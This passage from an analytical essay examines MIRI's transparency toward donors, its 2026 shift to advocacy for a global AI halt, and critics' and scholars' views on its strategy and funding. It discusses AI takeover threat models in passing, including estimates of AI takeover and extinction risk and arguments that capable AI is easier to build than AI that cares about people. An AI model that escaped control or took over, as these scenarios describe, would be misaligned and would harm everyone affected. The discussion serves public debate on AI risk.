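In the comments on the appeal, one reader asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the previous several years. The reader believed that MIRI had deliberately kept most of its work private, which might suit large donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give their costs, the hours worked on them, and whether they were still running.

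A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason for the missing list. The employee said MIRI published some outputs and budgets in some years, but wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one. MIRI was appealing only to donors who are happy to fund a series of experiments, most of which will fail, the employee said, and donors who want to buy a specific known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

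The reader pointed out that other charities with changing projects still answered such questions, and asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. Speaking personally, the employee named the book and the theoretical research on agents that began in 2013. The employee also thought the more recent research push had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee said MIRI's staff seemed fairly good at estimating a project's chance of success, but could not offer any comparison that would help an outsider predict the results of future projects.

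This frank answer gave some donors a good reason to go elsewhere. It also shows how little the end of secrecy had changed for donors who wanted to measure results. Anyone could now read the book and the draft treaty, but not find out what each had cost or what difference it had made. MIRI could easily have supported the claim that it estimates its chances well by publishing past estimates next to the results, as it had once done for its research.

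### MIRI in 2026

In 2026 MIRI resembled a campaign group with a policy institute attached. In the June newsletter its staff reported an article in The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, calling for the United States to lead a global halt. They also listed six new governance papers, seven translations of the book, and a talk by Soares at Harvard, with listeners surveyed on their views before and after. They asked readers to contact their political representatives. The governance team wrote a summary for general readers of an earlier paper comparing four ways of governing AI. In that comparison, only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

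MIRI's recruits had also changed since 2013, when it was looking for mathematicians. In *MIRI Newsletter #124*, from late 2025, Stewart (2025) welcomed a data scientist and a former director for Pakistan at the White House National Security Council. Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

The largest burst of public attention came from outside MIRI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

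That was close to what MIRI had been asking for, but it is hard to say how much credit MIRI deserves. Ansari was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer. MIRI's book may have prepared some politicians to take such warnings seriously, and Yudkowsky's ideas had shaped the field in which Coxon worked. But people inside AI companies might have spoken out, and politicians might have listened, without the book. A donor cannot tell from the number of headlines whether the campaign made a difference.

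MIRI did not soften its own demands. In an interview published in October and reported by IBTimes UK, Soares called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and favour specialised uses such as cancer research. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 50 per cent. By early December MIRI had published a position paper by Aaron Scher of its governance team, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. MIRI was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book, and none of the latest posts on its website was an appeal for money.

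### Whether research still pays more

One of the clearest objections to the 2024 strategy came from Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, and appeared in a footnote to the update. She agreed that communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on questions such as how regulators could measure whether an AI system was safe. She thought strong technical arguments for officials and AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also thought influencing decision-makers at the companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

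Almost three years later, governments had not agreed to a halt, so by that measure her doubts about quick regulatory success look justified. MIRI had followed part of her advice, since its governance team studied technical questions such as how to verify what computer chips are being used for. It had not followed the rest, and spent more on outreach than on all its research combined.

A commenter on the update made the harsher prediction that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. In that case, the change would do harm even if MIRI's own researchers had little left to contribute, because an organisation that helped create the field would be telling newcomers that the field's work was nearly hopeless. MIRI would presumably answer that a discouraging statement can still be true, and that researchers will need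 the time a halt would give them.

The disagreement depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If solving it requires decades of new theory, a few more years of work will hardly help, and buying time comes first. If ordinary research can make advanced systems safe enough, MIRI gave up too soon. Paul Christiano, who took part in MIRI's 2012 workshop and later reviewed its papers for Open Philanthropy, had long been among the more optimistic researchers. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

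Christiano still disagreed with parts of MIRI's position. In lectures later that year, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the world should probably slow down now, and explained why shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. Meanwhile he led the Alignment Research Center, which was working on a theoretical backup in case today's safety methods fail completely. His example suggests that someone can support a slowdown without giving up research, though an organisation with $8 million a year still has to choose how much to spend on each.

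### Whether the campaign costs credibility

Other critics thought MIRI was damaging its case by overstating it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers almost no empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and opened by saying that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world, so they have an interest in the book being wrong. Their complaint is still serious, because if no observation before the catastrophe could count against the theory, policymakers cannot check it until it is too late.

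One defender replied that it is silly to demand direct evidence about a machine that does not exist yet, and that people can reason soundly from the structure of a situation. He added that when researchers produce worrying behaviour in experiments, sceptics dismiss the experiments as artificial. His reply addresses the demand for proof better than the criticism that MIRI is too certain. Such reasoning can justify a treaty if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, but MIRI's title makes the stronger claim that everyone dies.

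Under the 2025 appeal, another critic asked why Yudkowsky's conclusion hadn't changed when AI had. He had developed his views before neural networks became dominant, the critic argued, and today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might give them something like human values. The MIRI employee answered that the argument never depended on how engineers build the system. The employee said that making an AI capable enough to transform the world is much easier than making one that also cares about people, and that giving a system the right goals is harder still when nobody understands its insides. The reply is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 about relying on an AI's limitations. It leaves open whether building systems by training them on human writing makes the right goals easier to reach.

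The same critic thought that MIRI's leaders responded angrily to disagreement, and that this would matter more now that their job was persuasion. Some sympathetic readers had also worried about tone. One found the TIME article not professional enough, and hoped that Yudkowsky would adopt the calm manner Bourgon had shown in a podcast. But another reader, whose group had measured the article's effect on its audience, called the numbers "actually pretty good". A style that puts off specialists may work well on general readers, whom MIRI now needed more than it had in 2013.

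### Scholars on donors' influence

The two gifts of early 2026 bear on the wider question of how much a few rich people decide what the whole field does. Campos and Schiff examined this question in an academic book chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by reviewing published histories, news reports and the movement's own writings. They describe MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the early centre of the field, and say that power shifted in 2015 and 2016 towards people who were less pessimistic about alignment and closer to industry. They name Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei as the key figures.

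Money was a large part of that shift. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023, and Campos and Schiff argue that this money let the funder express its strategic preferences and ideology in many ways at once, from student fellowships to new organisations. Its grants did little to change MIRI's own research direction, but by funding many other groups, it made MIRI's approach a much smaller part of the field.

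Open Philanthropy seems to have played a small part in funding MIRI's later work. MIRI's undated *Top Contributors* list puts Open Philanthropy's total at $15.9 million, only about $1.2 million more than it had granted by February 2020. Vitalik Buterin is second with $5.4 million, about seven times what he gave in the 2017 fundraiser.

Campos and Schiff also point out that if no extinction happens, funders cannot easily tell which grant helped. People can even disagree about whether a grant helped or did harm. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and critics say this sped up dangerous research. Defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Both sides are arguing about what would have happened without the grant, which cannot be determined from a grant report.

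They see a danger in depending on a handful of donors, and cite Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall as an example. They also suspect that close friendships between funders and AI companies discourage grants that the companies would find too hostile. MIRI's finances in 2026 support the first concern, since one man's gift was larger than its annual spending. But the gift is some evidence against the second, because it went to an organisation trying to shut down the companies' most important work, though a single gift doesn't establish how often funders turned such work down.

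The chapter's comparison with other social movements bears most directly on MIRI's new strategy. Campaigners for animals and the climate presented their causes early as social problems that ordinary people could act on, whereas AI safety began as a technical problem for experts. Campos and Schiff think the movement therefore missed out on broad support, small donors and the "radical flank effect", in which extreme campaigners make moderate ones look reasonable. Since 2023 MIRI has been well placed to act as the radical flank, and its demand for a shutdown may make Christiano's slowdown sound more acceptable. But Campos and Schiff note that scholars still debate this effect and have found that radicals can also harm a cause, and MIRI's critics could cite examples of such harm.

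They did no interviews for their study and did not measure how grants affected what anyone researched, and they call for historical and interview-based work. Some of their dates are doubtful. For example, they date MIRI's turn to the dangers of AI to 2005, but MIRI puts it at about 2003. They also wrote before MIRI's book, when they could find little sign that AI safety had reached the general public.
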